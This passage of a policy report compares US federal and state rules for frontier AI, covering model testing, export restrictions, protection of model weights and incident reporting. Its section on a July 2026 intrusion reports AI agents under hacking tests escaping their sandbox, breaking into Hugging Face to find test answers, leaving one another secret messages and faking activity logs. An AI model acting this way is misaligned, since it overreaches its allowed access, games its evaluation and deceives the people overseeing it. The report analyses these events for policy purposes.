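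3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to select those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although some news reports describe them as a period before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 June, the government could have it from 2 May, even if the public release came in July or never happened. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be within the terms of the order. Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier draft had 90 days.

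The federal order defines a "covered frontier model" by its hacking ability, whereas the state laws define a frontier model by an amount of computation. Anyone with the training records can check the state threshold, but only people with access to the classified benchmark can check the federal one. A small but very efficient model might be covered federally and fall outside the state laws. A model that could help an amateur make a nerve agent but was poor at hacking would not qualify for the federal designation. The order leaves chemical and biological testing to other arrangements, such as CAISI's agreements.

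The order also states that nothing in its section on testing authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Officials therefore cannot use this section as the legal basis for such a requirement, but it does not stop them from using another law to restrict a model.

Participation is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service says this could leave gaps if major developers decline, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. Developers declining would matter most if they were the ones with the weakest safeguards.

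### Restrictions from outside the order

Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models without using it. In a private letter of 12 June, the department required Anthropic to get permission before any foreign national, anywhere, used Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Fable 5 was the public version of the same class of model, with extra safeguards. The department used export controls, which limit foreigners' access to sensitive American technology. The restriction covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so it was very hard to comply with while the models remained on sale, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers.

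Gold (2026) explains in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* that the government acted after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users Mythos-level capabilities. Anthropic replied that the techniques were simple and that similar ones worked on other companies' public models. If that was right, the government's letter singled Anthropic out for a weakness that its competitors shared. Outsiders could not check Anthropic's claim because there was no public account of the tests.

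Commerce let selected organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls four days later. Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, wording typical of a licensing regime. In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols and standards for its future models. Also in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

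The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on 26 June, argued that these events confirmed its prediction that the order would create a de facto licensing regime. The evidence supports a slightly different conclusion, because Commerce used export controls rather than the order, and the voluntary framework did not yet exist. But a company deciding in August whether to volunteer would have remembered what happened to Anthropic in June, and would have had good reason to think that refusing might lead to something worse than a 30-day review.

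### What agencies did after the 60-day deadline

The administration finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and arranged to discuss it with companies on 4 August, but a White House official gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way.

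There is no public list of the models that agencies have reviewed or designated. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* (2026) reports that participants did not have to publish their results or disclose that they took part, though Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra. Reviews seem to have continued with the next models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, Politico's sources said that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to let American authorities test their new models before Britain's AI Security Institute received them. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model".

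Neither company had confirmed the request when ITPro published its article. If the account is accurate, the policy's drawback is that the better-funded British institute might find dangers that American testers miss. The institute tested Astra before its release, so the policy may have allowed exceptions or changed over the summer.

The signatories of the September 2026 White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord doesn't add a government test, and an auditor working for a company would not have the classified benchmark unless the government shared it.

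### Bills that would make testing compulsory

The most direct proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would require every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department and to hand over material such as code, training data and model weights on request. The programme would include classified tests and attempts by expert teams to defeat the model's safeguards. A developer that did not take part could not lawfully deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

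The bill requires testing but sets no standard that a model must pass, which makes it less like drug approval than it first appears. A developer that cooperated with the testing could receive an alarming report and still release its model. However, the department would have to propose a permanent oversight system to Congress, and that system could include a power to block releases.

Compulsory testing would prevent developers from declining tests, but it would also create a queue. Two companies released three models on a single day in September, and the Energy Department would need to recruit from the same small pool of experts as CAISI. If tests took a month and the department could run only two at a time, the third model would have to wait regardless of how dangerous it was. Congress could avoid this by funding the programme adequately or exempting minor updates, but a threshold based on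 computation does not distinguish minor updates from important ones.

The Congressional Research Service also says that H.R. 6356, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. As its title suggests, the bill mainly addresses discrimination, so it would do little about weapons.

### What the states can check

A state can require a developer to report on its own tests and penalize false reports, but it has no right to classified information about weapons or foreign hackers, so it cannot check the reports against that information.

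Larkfield AI, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, tests a new model on 50 public hacking challenges, and the model solves 15. Larkfield's framework treats any score below 25 as safe, so the company publishes the result and releases the model. The NSA then tests the same model and finds that it can reliably exploit a type of flaw that a foreign intelligence service is using against American water companies. Larkfield's report remains accurate, but a state official could read all of it, including the confidential parts, and not learn what the NSA found.

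Some state officials hold federal security clearances under a programme that President Obama established in 2010. But a clearance only makes them eligible to see classified information, and the agency that holds the information must still decide that they need to know it. Executive Order 14409 provides for sharing test results with developers and researchers "as appropriate" and does not mention state regulators. It mentions state authorities only as possible users of cyber defence tools, including covered frontier models. A state might therefore use a model to protect its networks without learning why the NSA considered the model dangerous.

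Classified knowledge can inform a safeguard without being published. In 2025, Anthropic and the Energy Department's nuclear security agency built a filter that distinguishes dangerous questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones. The agency supplied a list of warning signs at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic's engineers use it. A federal agency could give New York's new office something similar, such as a list of topics that a credible biological assessment should cover, but no state or federal law requires it to.

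The state laws allow for federal secrecy. SB 53 lets a developer redact documents to protect national security or comply with federal law. The developer must keep the unredacted version for five years but does not need the state's agreement before redacting, so it could use the exception to hide an embarrassing result. It would risk a penalty if the Attorney General later obtained the full document and found nothing sensitive in it.

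All three laws also exclude lawful activity of the federal government from catastrophic risk. If the military used a Larkfield model in an authorized operation that disabled an enemy's power grid, the damage would not count. The exclusion covers only the government's activity, so Larkfield would still have to assess the risk of a criminal doing the same with the version it sells to the public.

### What happens after a bad result

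| Measure | Status | Who judges the risk | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Voluntary | CAISI and the developer | The developer decides |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, but voluntary for developers | NSA director, on cyber capability | The developer may offer early access; no duty to delay or change the model |
| State frontier laws | Binding in California; from 2027 in New York and, in stages, Illinois | The developer | A published summary, and a penalty if the developer breaks its own framework or lies |
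| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill | Energy Department | A report, with no automatic bar on release |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Secretary of Commerce | An order to suspend or restrict the model |

Among these measures, only the FRONTIER Act would give the government an express power to stop a model because it is too dangerous. The Secretary of Commerce could issue the 45-day provisional order on a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The 90-day final order would need a written finding. Each order would have to state what the developer must do to have it lifted.

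According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, a violation would cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful one would be a crime. If Larkfield ignored a provisional order for its full 45 days, it could owe $450 million, more than a fifth of its annual revenue. California's maximum penalty for a company that breaks a promise in its own framework is $1 million. The federal penalty is large enough to change almost any company's decision. That is sensible for a power meant for emergencies, but it would make a mistaken order very expensive.

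The bill has safeguards against mistakes. A developer could ask for a quick administrative hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Congress would receive every order. These protections would work less well if the main evidence came from a classified test whose results the developer's lawyers were not cleared to read.

Emergency orders would also become the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If this had been law in June 2026, Commerce probably could not have cited such a risk to restrict a model through a private letter to Anthropic, with no expiry date and no hearing. It might still have sent the letter, arguing that its concern was foreign access rather than catastrophe. The clause's value would depend on whether courts accepted that distinction.

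### Secrecy and the NSA's role

Some secrecy is easy to defend. Hickok (2026) criticises the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but recognises that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Publishing the benchmark would also spoil it as a test of American models, because developers could train on the questions and score as high or as low as they liked.

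There is a similar case for the NSA's leading role. It knows how foreign governments attack networks, and its staff can judge whether a model's exploit would work against a real target. CAISI would struggle to match this on its current budget. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued in a post quoted in IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models* that the government can see threats and use classified systems that companies cannot. He is right, though OpenAI has an interest in good relations with its reviewers.

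Critics have a stronger case against the secrecy around the rest of the framework. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. Smaller developers and researchers cannot find out what the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently, and a start-up that has not seen the framework's terms can't sensibly decide whether to accept them. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

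The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies to obtain the unclassified parts of the framework, including the terms of participation and the rules on access to models. A White House spokesperson responded that officials would not "broadcast" material just because it was unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and it was unclear which models it covered, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

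If part of the framework is unclassified, as the spokesperson's answer suggests, the need to protect test questions does not explain why the public can't read that part. An examination board, for example, can publish its rules and appeals procedure without publishing next year's paper.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that if the government helps choose early partners, officials could punish companies they are in conflict with, Tom's Hardware reports. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon for designating it a supply-chain risk. That dispute does not prove that anyone has misused a model review, but published criteria would make misuse easier to detect and honest reviews easier to defend.

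The NSA both helps to set the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outside body to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. The paper also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners.

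They depend on the Defense Department, which sponsors their work and includes the NSA. They could probably catch a technical mistake in the benchmark, but they would be in a weak position to accuse their sponsor of treating a company unfairly. The NSA also has an interest in the models it reviews. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of 5 June told national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff. A model that is unusually good at breaking into networks endangers American companies, but it could also help the NSA spy on foreign ones. CAISI or another civilian office should therefore at least see the NSA's results and be able to record a disagreement.

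## How are model theft and safety incidents handled at each level?

Federal and state policymakers both want AI developers to protect their model weights from theft and report serious safety incidents to officials. Three states have passed laws requiring large developers to describe their security, and California already requires reports of critical safety incidents. Congress has asked for security standards for the AI that the military buys, but a general federal duty to report incidents has only been proposed, in a draft and a bill. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another AI company, and California officials concluded that the state's reporting duty did not apply.

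### Who sets a standard for protecting weights?

California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against both insiders and outsiders. New York and Illinois copied this requirement. None of the three states sets a minimum level of security, so each developer decides how strong its protections are.

Suppose Larkfield AI, the hypothetical developer, writes in its framework that only 40 employees can access its model weights. If 400 have access, it has broken its framework and could owe a penalty. If it had written only that it limits access "as appropriate", the same 400 would probably not be a violation. Larkfield may redact details that would help an attacker, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether the protections are adequate.

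The FRONTIER Act imposes a similar duty to describe security measures, but it could lead to a real standard. According to the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, which would have to address the security of weights. It is unclear whether these requirements would set a minimum level of protection or only a minimum amount of description. An IVO would also judge whether very large developers' safeguards were adequate. In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could forbid the use of a model unless the developer had put specified security measures in place.

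Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 contains the clearest requirement for a security standard in enacted federal law. It directs the Defense Department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, including model weights, and to build that framework into its procurement rules. The department decides the technical details, and companies take on the duties only if they accept a contract.

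Even for a contractor, security depends heavily on which copy of the weights the contract covers. If Larkfield sold the Pentagon the same model it sells to everyone else, strictly protecting the military's copy would achieve little while another copy was stored on a poorly guarded commercial server.

Federal guidance is more specific than the state laws but voluntary. In 2024 the NSA, CISA, the FBI and partner agencies abroad published advice on deploying AI securely. It recommends, for example, that organisations isolate weight storage and harden the interfaces that software uses to access the weights. The White House's AI Action Plan likewise only offers developers help.

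A developer could make this guidance binding on itself under SB 53 by adopting it in the part of its framework that covers national standards.

### What must a developer report?

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorized access to or theft of a frontier model's weights, loss of control of a frontier model, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls.

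The California and federal texts differ by only a few words on theft and loss of control. California's SB 53 counts unauthorized access to, modification of, or theft of model weights as a safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and loss of control only if it is "causing death or bodily injury". The federal FRONTIER Act includes both categories without requiring death or injury.

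*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says that California, New York and Illinois define safety incidents identically. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft Great American AI Act dropped the states' requirement of actual harm but also left out deception.

| | Theft of weights | Loss of control | Deception of the developer | Usual deadline | Recipient |
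|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Only with death or injury | Only with death or injury | Yes, under conditions | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same | Same | Same | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| SB 315 (from 2027) | Same | Same | Same | 72 hours | State emergency management agency |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes | Yes | No | 15 days | CAISI |
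| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes | Yes | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

California's SB 53 and both federal texts shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 53 then requires the developer to tell whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police, while the FRONTIER Act specifies a law enforcement agency.

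The injury condition matters most for theft. Suppose an engineer at Larkfield copies the weights of its best model in March and sells them to a foreign government, and Larkfield finds out a week later. The FRONTIER Act would give Larkfield 72 hours to tell the Under Secretary, but SB 53 would not require a report because nobody had been hurt. If the buyer used the model in September to attack a hospital's computers and a patient died, the theft would become reportable in California, but only after the months in which a warning could have helped. Even then, Larkfield might never learn that its model was involved, because it cannot monitor a copy on someone else's machines.

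The condition also has the odd effect of requiring companies to report some minor incidents but not some far more damaging ones. Larkfield would have to tell California if it lost control of a model and one person broke a wrist as a result. It would not have to report a loss of control that injured nobody but caused $900 million of damage, just under the threshold for a catastrophic risk, unless the model had also deceived the company.

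The part of the same California act that protects whistleblowers uses a slightly broader definition, under which theft of weights also counts if it causes damage to, or loss of, property. A stolen trade secret might itself be such a loss. But that definition only helps decide which employees the act protects, and does not widen the company's duty to report.

The FRONTIER Act may go too far in the other direction. The bill has no exception for trivial cases, so "unauthorized access" to weights would include an employee who opened a file out of curiosity and closed it again. An official who received dozens of such reports could easily overlook a report about a spy. Congress could fix this by limiting the clause to access that gave someone a realistic chance to copy or alter the weights. The narrower clause would still cover a theft that had not yet hurt anyone.

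### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with its usual safety filters switched off, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the open internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

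The models took about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a Politico report quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. In August, an OpenAI representative told California legislators that the company had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). No physical injuries are known.

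SB 53 was the only one of the five texts in force. OpenAI knew of its models' role by 21 July at the latest, so any report to California's Office of Emergency Services would have been due by 5 August. The clauses on theft of weights and loss of control did not apply without an injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion. That left only the deception clause, which has three conditions.

One condition is that the model used deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell from public accounts whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Faking logs that the developer relies on looks very much like deception.

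The deception must also occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion appears only in the deception clause and covers only tests meant to provoke deception. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so the exclusion probably did not apply, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

The remaining condition is that the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy. The incident caused limited financial harm, far short of mass injury or billion-dollar losses. But SB 53 lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one way a catastrophe could occur. An attorney general could argue that agents able to carry out and disguise such an attack had shown that the risk was materially higher than anyone had known. This argument is reasonable,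 but a court could easily reject it.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the state Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He said this before METR's findings about the logs came out, so his answer may not settle the matter. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who enforces SB 53, has announced an investigation and could interpret the clause differently.

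### Would the other laws and bills have applied?

If the New York and Illinois laws had been in force, the same uncertain clause would have applied with a deadline of about 24 July. Under the Great American AI Act draft, OpenAI would probably have had to tell CAISI by 5 August because it had lost control of its models. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would probably have had to tell the Under Secretary by 24 July.

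The FRONTIER Act does not define loss of control, so OpenAI could argue that it never lost control for good because it stopped the tests once it discovered the problem. That argument would be weak, since its agents had left their test environment and attacked a stranger's servers for several days. Anthropic would have a better argument. It found three cases where its models got into real organisations' systems, but they had not escaped, because the test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake.

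It is also uncertain when the reporting period would begin. The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours would start when a developer had enough information to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. Mission Local reports that OpenAI has acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. Depending on what its staff saw, an official could argue that an earlier loss of control was reportable then, weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

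All five texts also depend on whether at least one of the models was trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI's most capable models in 2026 seem likely to exceed that threshold, but outsiders cannot easily confirm it.

Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act would have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face about the incident. OpenAI did contact Hugging Face, but other developers might not contact the victim. The victim of an escaped model may need the information more urgently than any official because it must decide which systems to shut down and which passwords to replace. Ordinary breach-notification laws address a different problem, mainly protecting people whose personal data was taken.

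### Did OpenAI report to California anyway?

There is no public confirmation that OpenAI filed a report under SB 53. According to KQED, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but that could mean the FBI, CAISI or a state office. Developers submit incident reports confidentially through Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests. The state's annual summaries will be anonymous, so they may not show whether OpenAI filed a report either.

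The Office of Emergency Services defended the law's narrow scope, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable for break-ins that could happen to any company, but less persuasive here because the company's own models carried out the attack.

Arnold and Llerena have the stronger argument. Officials need reports partly to find out whether an incident involved deception or a higher risk, yet SB 53 makes the duty to report depend on those same facts. The report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. California would not have learned from such a report how long OpenAI took to notice the escape or whether there had been earlier warnings, so Arnold and Llerena also want officials to have powers to investigate.

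Fifteen Republican state attorneys general opened an inquiry into OpenAI, according to *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack* (Whitford, 2026). Members of Congress asked the company for records, with little success. The outside researchers OpenAI invited could cover only 18 days, and they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

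OpenAI itself asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, Fortune (2026) reported. Senator Wiener, who has an interest in defending his vetoed bill, SB 1047, told Mission Local that it would have covered the incident.

### Should developers have to report the same incident twice?

From 1 January 2027, a developer could have to report one incident to three states, and a federal duty would add a fourth recipient. For a large developer, sending a short form to each office is easier than deciding which definitions the incident meets, because the same engineers are still trying to contain it. If a theft injured nobody, the developer would have to report it to the Commerce Department but not to California, and could face a penalty for misjudging either duty.

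Offices that receive the same incident report could also make conflicting requests. One might ask Larkfield to shut down a compromised server immediately, while another might want it left running to preserve evidence. Every extra copy of a report about an unrepaired weakness gives hackers another chance to steal that information.

The case for a second recipient is that the first may do nothing. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both require officials to review developers' reports, but neither sets a deadline. CAISI lost two directors within months in 2026, and a report that arrived during such a change could sit unread. A federal agency that uses a developer's models may also be reluctant to press that developer, while a state emergency office has less to lose and works with local police and hospitals. In other cases, the state might be slow to act or might read its own law too narrowly.

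The events of July also show that people outside government can learn a lot from an incident. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found its three cases. A confidential report to one office would not have prompted that search unless officials had passed on a warning. Reporting to a second office would make a warning more likely, but a duty to alert other developers would be more direct.

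SB 53 already lets the Office of Emergency Services avoid duplicate reporting by accepting compliance with a federal rule that is at least as strict, even if that rule doesn't require developers to send anything to California. Developers would file one less report, but the state might not get a copy. If they sent a common form to every office at once, California would still get its copy with little extra work. Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a full report would interfere with stopping the incident, developers could send a brief notice first and the details once it is over. The governments would still have to agree on what counts as an incident, and the main obstacle is the injury condition.

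## How do federal and state rules rely on each other?

Federal and state rules are linked in several ways. California can choose to accept compliance with a federal incident rule, states have written outside standards into their laws, a bill in Congress would let state attorneys general enforce a federal act, and a presidential order directs federal agencies to help states defend their networks. Most of the links that can work today are references to standards. The others depend on a federal law that doesn't exist yet or on help that agencies are free to limit.

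| Link | Where it appears | Can it work now? |
|---|---|---|
| A federal incident rule replaces the state one | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Hardly, because no general federal duty exists |
| Developers' plans cover national standards | The same three laws | Yes in California |
| A legal defence refers to NIST guidance | Texas's AI act | Yes |
| A federal contract overrides state duties | SB 53 | Yes |
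| State attorneys general enforce a federal act | FRONTIER Act | No, it is a bill |
| Federal agencies help states with cyber defence | Executive Order 14409 | Yes, if agencies have the money |

### Federal compliance in place of a state report

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the formal name of SB 53, sets two conditions for a federal substitute. Its standards for incident reporting must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The substitution then works as follows:

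1. The state's Office of Emergency Services adopts a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document.
2. A developer tells the office that it intends to comply through the federal text.
3. As long as the developer meets the federal standards, it also satisfies California's section on incident reporting.
4. If it falls short of the federal standards, it violates California law.

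The developer can withdraw its declaration, and the office must revoke the designation if the federal text no longer meets the conditions.

California could make voluntary federal advice enforceable because guidance documents qualify for designation. Suppose CAISI published guidance that asked developers to report any theft of model weights within three days. Larkfield AI, the hypothetical developer, could normally ignore it. If California designated the guidance and Larkfield chose to comply with state rules by following it, reporting a theft on the fifth day could lead to a state penalty, even if nobody had been hurt and California's own rules required no report. Larkfield would probably choose this route only if it was already following the guidance.

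California has little to designate yet, because Congress has not imposed a general duty to report AI incidents and CAISI's draft guidance on benchmarks deals with testing.

California would have found it difficult to decide whether the draft Great American AI Act was "substantially equivalent" to SB 53, because the draft was stricter on theft and loss of control but left out deception. New York could more easily have rejected the draft, because the draft's reporting deadline was much later than the state's.

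New York has a similar clause for incident reports, and its own regulator designates the federal text. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), developers that use the clause must send copies of their federal filings. California does not require this.

Illinois sets a stricter condition for accepting a federal text but gives developers broader relief. In the version of SB 315 that one chamber of the General Assembly sent to the other, a federal text qualifies only if it also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Under that version, a developer that follows a qualifying text counts as complying with the whole act. Morrison Foerster describes the signed law more narrowly, as creating a process for federal compliance to satisfy "corresponding requirements".

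The difference could affect Illinois's anonymous reporting channel for employees. If a designated federal law did not require such a channel, Larkfield might argue that it no longer had to provide one. The state could reply that the clause excuses a developer only "to the extent" that it meets federal requirements, and that the federal law has no requirements on this subject. The state's reading seems better, because otherwise a federal law on incidents and audits could cancel duties that Congress had never considered.

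Illinois's emergency agency "shall" designate at least one federal text, while California's office "may" do so. But no federal law requires the audits that Illinois asks for, so the agency will presumably have to leave its list of designated texts empty. The White House accord promises external auditors, but it is probably not a "law, regulation, or guidance document".

SB 3444, the other Illinois bill, would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, according to the Illinois General Assembly's summary. Under an equivalence clause, a state can still punish a developer that ignores the federal rule, but if SB 3444 had lapsed, only federal officials could have done so.

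### Where California gives way

SB 53 also defers to federal contracts. It does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. Suppose the Pentagon bought a special version of Larkfield's model under a contract that prohibited Larkfield from revealing that the version existed. Larkfield could deliver it without publishing the release report that SB 53 normally requires.

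The word "strictly" should limit the exception. If Larkfield could satisfy both the contract and the state by publishing a redacted report, the two would not strictly conflict. Still, a federal agency can use this clause to release a company from a state duty without a vote in Congress, and if the contract is secret, state officials may not find out.

Federal definitions could influence California's too. When the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definition of a frontier model, it must align them with any federal definition that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If the official raised it from 10^26 to 10^27 operations, California's department would have to recommend the same change unless it thought that would defeat SB 53's purposes, but the legislature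 could reject the recommendation.

Laws in California and Illinois allow, but do not require, state officials to pass incident reports to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

### How a change in NIST guidance changes state law

Large developers in California must explain in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards. SB 53 does not name NIST or any particular standard, so the effect of a NIST revision depends on how each framework is worded. If Larkfield promises to follow "the current version" of a NIST document, each revision changes what California can enforce against it. If it names the January 2026 version instead, a revision changes nothing until Larkfield updates its framework. A cautious lawyer would probably recommend naming the version.

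The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, includes a moving reference in the statute itself, which follows the latest version of the document it cites. The act covers AI systems of any size. It mostly bans specific abuses, such as building AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to commit crimes, and is not a frontier safety law.

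Under the act, a court may not hold a defendant liable if the defendant discovers its own violation in certain ways, such as through adversarial testing. An internal review also counts, but only if the defendant substantially complies with the "most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile, a guide to managing the risks of systems that produce text or images, or with another recognised risk framework. Following the profile is therefore not a complete defence, because the defendant must also have discovered the violation.

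Suppose a team at Larkfield deliberately builds a hiring tool that rejects applicants over 50. If the company's internal review discovered this in March, Larkfield would have a defence under Texas law. In April, NIST publishes a new version of its profile that recommends monthly checks of hiring tools, which Larkfield does not adopt. If the review instead discovers the problem in May, the Texas attorney general could argue that the company has lost its defence, even though Texas legislators have not changed the law.

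Larkfield could reasonably reply that one missing check does not prevent "substantial" compliance, or that it follows a recognised international framework instead. If it had found the problem by sending the tool fake applications from older workers, it could rely on adversarial testing and would not need to follow NIST. The act provides no grace period after a revision and does not specify whether the version that applies is the one in force when the company built the tool or when it discovered the problem.

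Federal officials could also make the Texas defence easier to obtain. The White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its main AI risk framework. If NIST made similar cuts to the profile, a company could do less and still keep its defence by following a weaker guide that Texas legislators had never seen.

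The defence may not matter much to a large company. Before suing, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, and the maximum penalty for a violation that cannot be fixed is $200,000. Continuing violations can cost up to $40,000 a day, which gives companies a better reason to find problems early.

Texas may not defend its power to enforce the act. When Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill in June 2025, he said that if federal law later prohibited states from enforcing AI rules, he would instruct state agencies to do whatever was necessary to protect Texas's federal funding.

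### State attorneys general as federal enforcers

The FRONTIER Act would let states help enforce a federal law. Under the U.S. House text, any state attorney general, even in a state with no frontier law of its own, could opt in to receive developers' incident reports and their summaries of risks from internal use. Those who opted in could also receive reports from the independent verification organizations that assess very large developers.

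An attorney general who opted in could ask a court to order compliance and could seek federal penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If Larkfield reported a theft of weights 30 days late, it could owe $30 million, 30 times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

Federal officials could take over these cases. Suppose New York's attorney general wants to sue Larkfield over the late report:

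1. New York must first send a copy of its complaint to the U.S. Attorney General and the Commerce Department, unless there is no time to do so before filing.
2. The U.S. Attorney General may join the case, argue any point and appeal.
3. If the U.S. Attorney General files a separate suit over the same violation, New York's case stops.
4. New York may continue if a court dismisses the federal suit without a binding decision on the merits.

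This means Larkfield doesn't have to fight two governments over the same late report, and makes conflicting interpretations of the law less likely. But an administration friendly to Larkfield could sue and settle for a token sum, and New York might then have no case. The bill would be fairer to the states if a court had to approve any such settlement after hearing their objections.

States might also struggle to opt in at all. Under the bill, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "may" write the rules for opting in, with no deadline, but has 180 days to write the rules for licensing verification organizations. An Under Secretary who did not want state involvement could decline to write the opt-in rules, and states would then have to argue in court that they could opt in without them.

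Even states that opted in would get less information than federal officials, who could demand the full verification report. If a state attorney general thought a developer had redacted too much of the public version, the bill's only remedy would be to ask the Under Secretary to review it within 30 days.

### Federal help with cyber defence

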